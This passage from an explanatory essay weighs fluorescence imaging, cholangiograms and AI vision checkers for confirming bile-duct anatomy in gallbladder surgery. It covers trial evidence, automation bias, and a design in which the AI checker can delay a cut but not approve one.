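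Fluorescence imaging is one candidate for a separate check. The surgical team gives the patient indocyanine green, a dye that passes into the bile and glows under near-infrared light, so the bile ducts stand out on a special camera. *Optimizing Indocyanine Green Fluorescence Cholangiography in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Tsavdaris, Geropoulos and colleagues, 2026) reviews 18 randomised studies with 2,832 patients. In a 2019 trial, surgeons could see the common bile duct after dissection in 75.7% of patients with fluorescence and 50.0% with ordinary light. They could see where the cystic duct joins it in 68.8% with fluorescence and 44.7% with ordinary light.

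The glow alone does not identify the cystic duct, because the common bile duct also carries bile. The junction between the two ducts is the useful evidence, but tissue can hide that too. In another study in the review, surgeons could see the junction with fluorescence in 32.8% of patients before dissection and 68.0% afterwards. Fluorescence is therefore only partly independent of the ordinary view, and it often fails to show the junction, so a checker should not treat an unseen junction as a pass.

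A cholangiogram shows more of the duct system than fluorescence does. In a trial that compared them, X-rays showed the right and left hepatic ducts in 85% of patients, and fluorescence showed them in 27%. Upper ducts missing from the X-ray were the warning that surgeons in Way's series often overlooked. A separate model could analyze the X-ray without being given the surgeon's or policy's identification of the tube. But a cholangiogram usually requires a small opening in the tube for the catheter, so the system would have to allow that cut before the check. Fluorescence doesn't require an opening and is quicker, taking a median of 2.0 minutes in the same trial compared with 4.8 for the X-ray.

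The individual trials and the review included too few bile duct injuries to show whether fluorescence prevents them, and Tsavdaris and colleagues warn against equating a better image with a safer operation. Still, if a checker has to catch errors in reading ordinary video, there is a stronger case for adding another kind of evidence, such as fluorescence, than for adding a second reading of the same video.

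### Should the surgeon still decide?

In the operating theatre, these systems have so far mostly advised surgeons. *The digital scalpel* (2026) describes one series of planned operations in which an AI system agreed with blinded experts about the view in every case. In another series, the system never confirmed the view when inflammation or distorted anatomy had prevented it. The perfect agreement in the first series is surprising because human raters agreed on only 71% of the Dutch videos. The most likely explanation is that the cases were clear-cut, since almost all the evidence comes from planned operations at single hospitals, with little inflammation.

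*AI-based computer vision as an adjunct tool for CVS documentation* mentions an earlier project in which surgeons using an AI platform raised their rate of achieving the view from 39.2% to 69.2% within three months. The surgeons in Strasbourg also improved sharply after a short talk, without any software, but lost part of the gain within a year. Three months is too short to know whether software makes the improvement last.

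A randomised trial could separate the effect of the software from that of the extra attention. Veeva's *AI and safety in laparoscopic cholecystectomy* describes one that compares operations with and without AI guidance, with 10 surgeons or fellows and 50 patients. Its primary outcome is whether surgeons achieve the view. BiotechHunter's *AI and Safety in Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports that the trial uses GoNoGoNet and a second model, started in September 2025, and is due to finish its main data collection in June 2026. The trial is far too small to show whether the guidance prevents bile duct injuries. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* found no controlled evidence that AI reduces these injuries, and recommends that such systems support surgeons and be able to abstain when uncertain.

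Grüter and colleagues imagine giving the software more authority, so that a green light would let a resident finish the operation alone and a red light would call in the surgeon. Xiang and colleagues reject this use of their own system because about half of its confirmations on the test videos were wrong at either threshold. They want a confirmation to prompt the surgeon's own check, not authorise clipping.

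The danger is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer over one's own observation. Suppose a surgeon supervising the robot would stop two of the three wrong cuts without a checker. The engineer then adds the checker that is misled by the picture in half of the cases, and it confirms an average of 1.65 of the three. If the surgeon keeps looking as carefully as before, at most one wrong cut gets through. If the surgeon stops looking whenever the checker confirms a cut, an average of 1.65 get through, and patients would be safer without the checker.

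When 19 in 20 red lights are false alarms, a surgeon has good reason to expect the next one to be false too, and may override it without looking. An explanation of what is missing could help, but Xiang and colleagues' system identified all the missing criteria in only 15% of disputed videos. A surgeon who checked only the criteria it named could therefore miss others.

Both problems are reasons to let the checker delay a cut but not approve one. The surgeon could record a judgement on each criterion before seeing the checker's answer, and the robot would clip only if both found every criterion met. The checker's approval would then come too late to influence the surgeon's initial judgement, and its objection would prompt the surgeon to re-examine the anatomy. This takes time in every operation, and it would not help if the same image misled both the surgeon and the checker. Then only a cholangiogram,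 fluorescence or further dissection could reveal the mistake.
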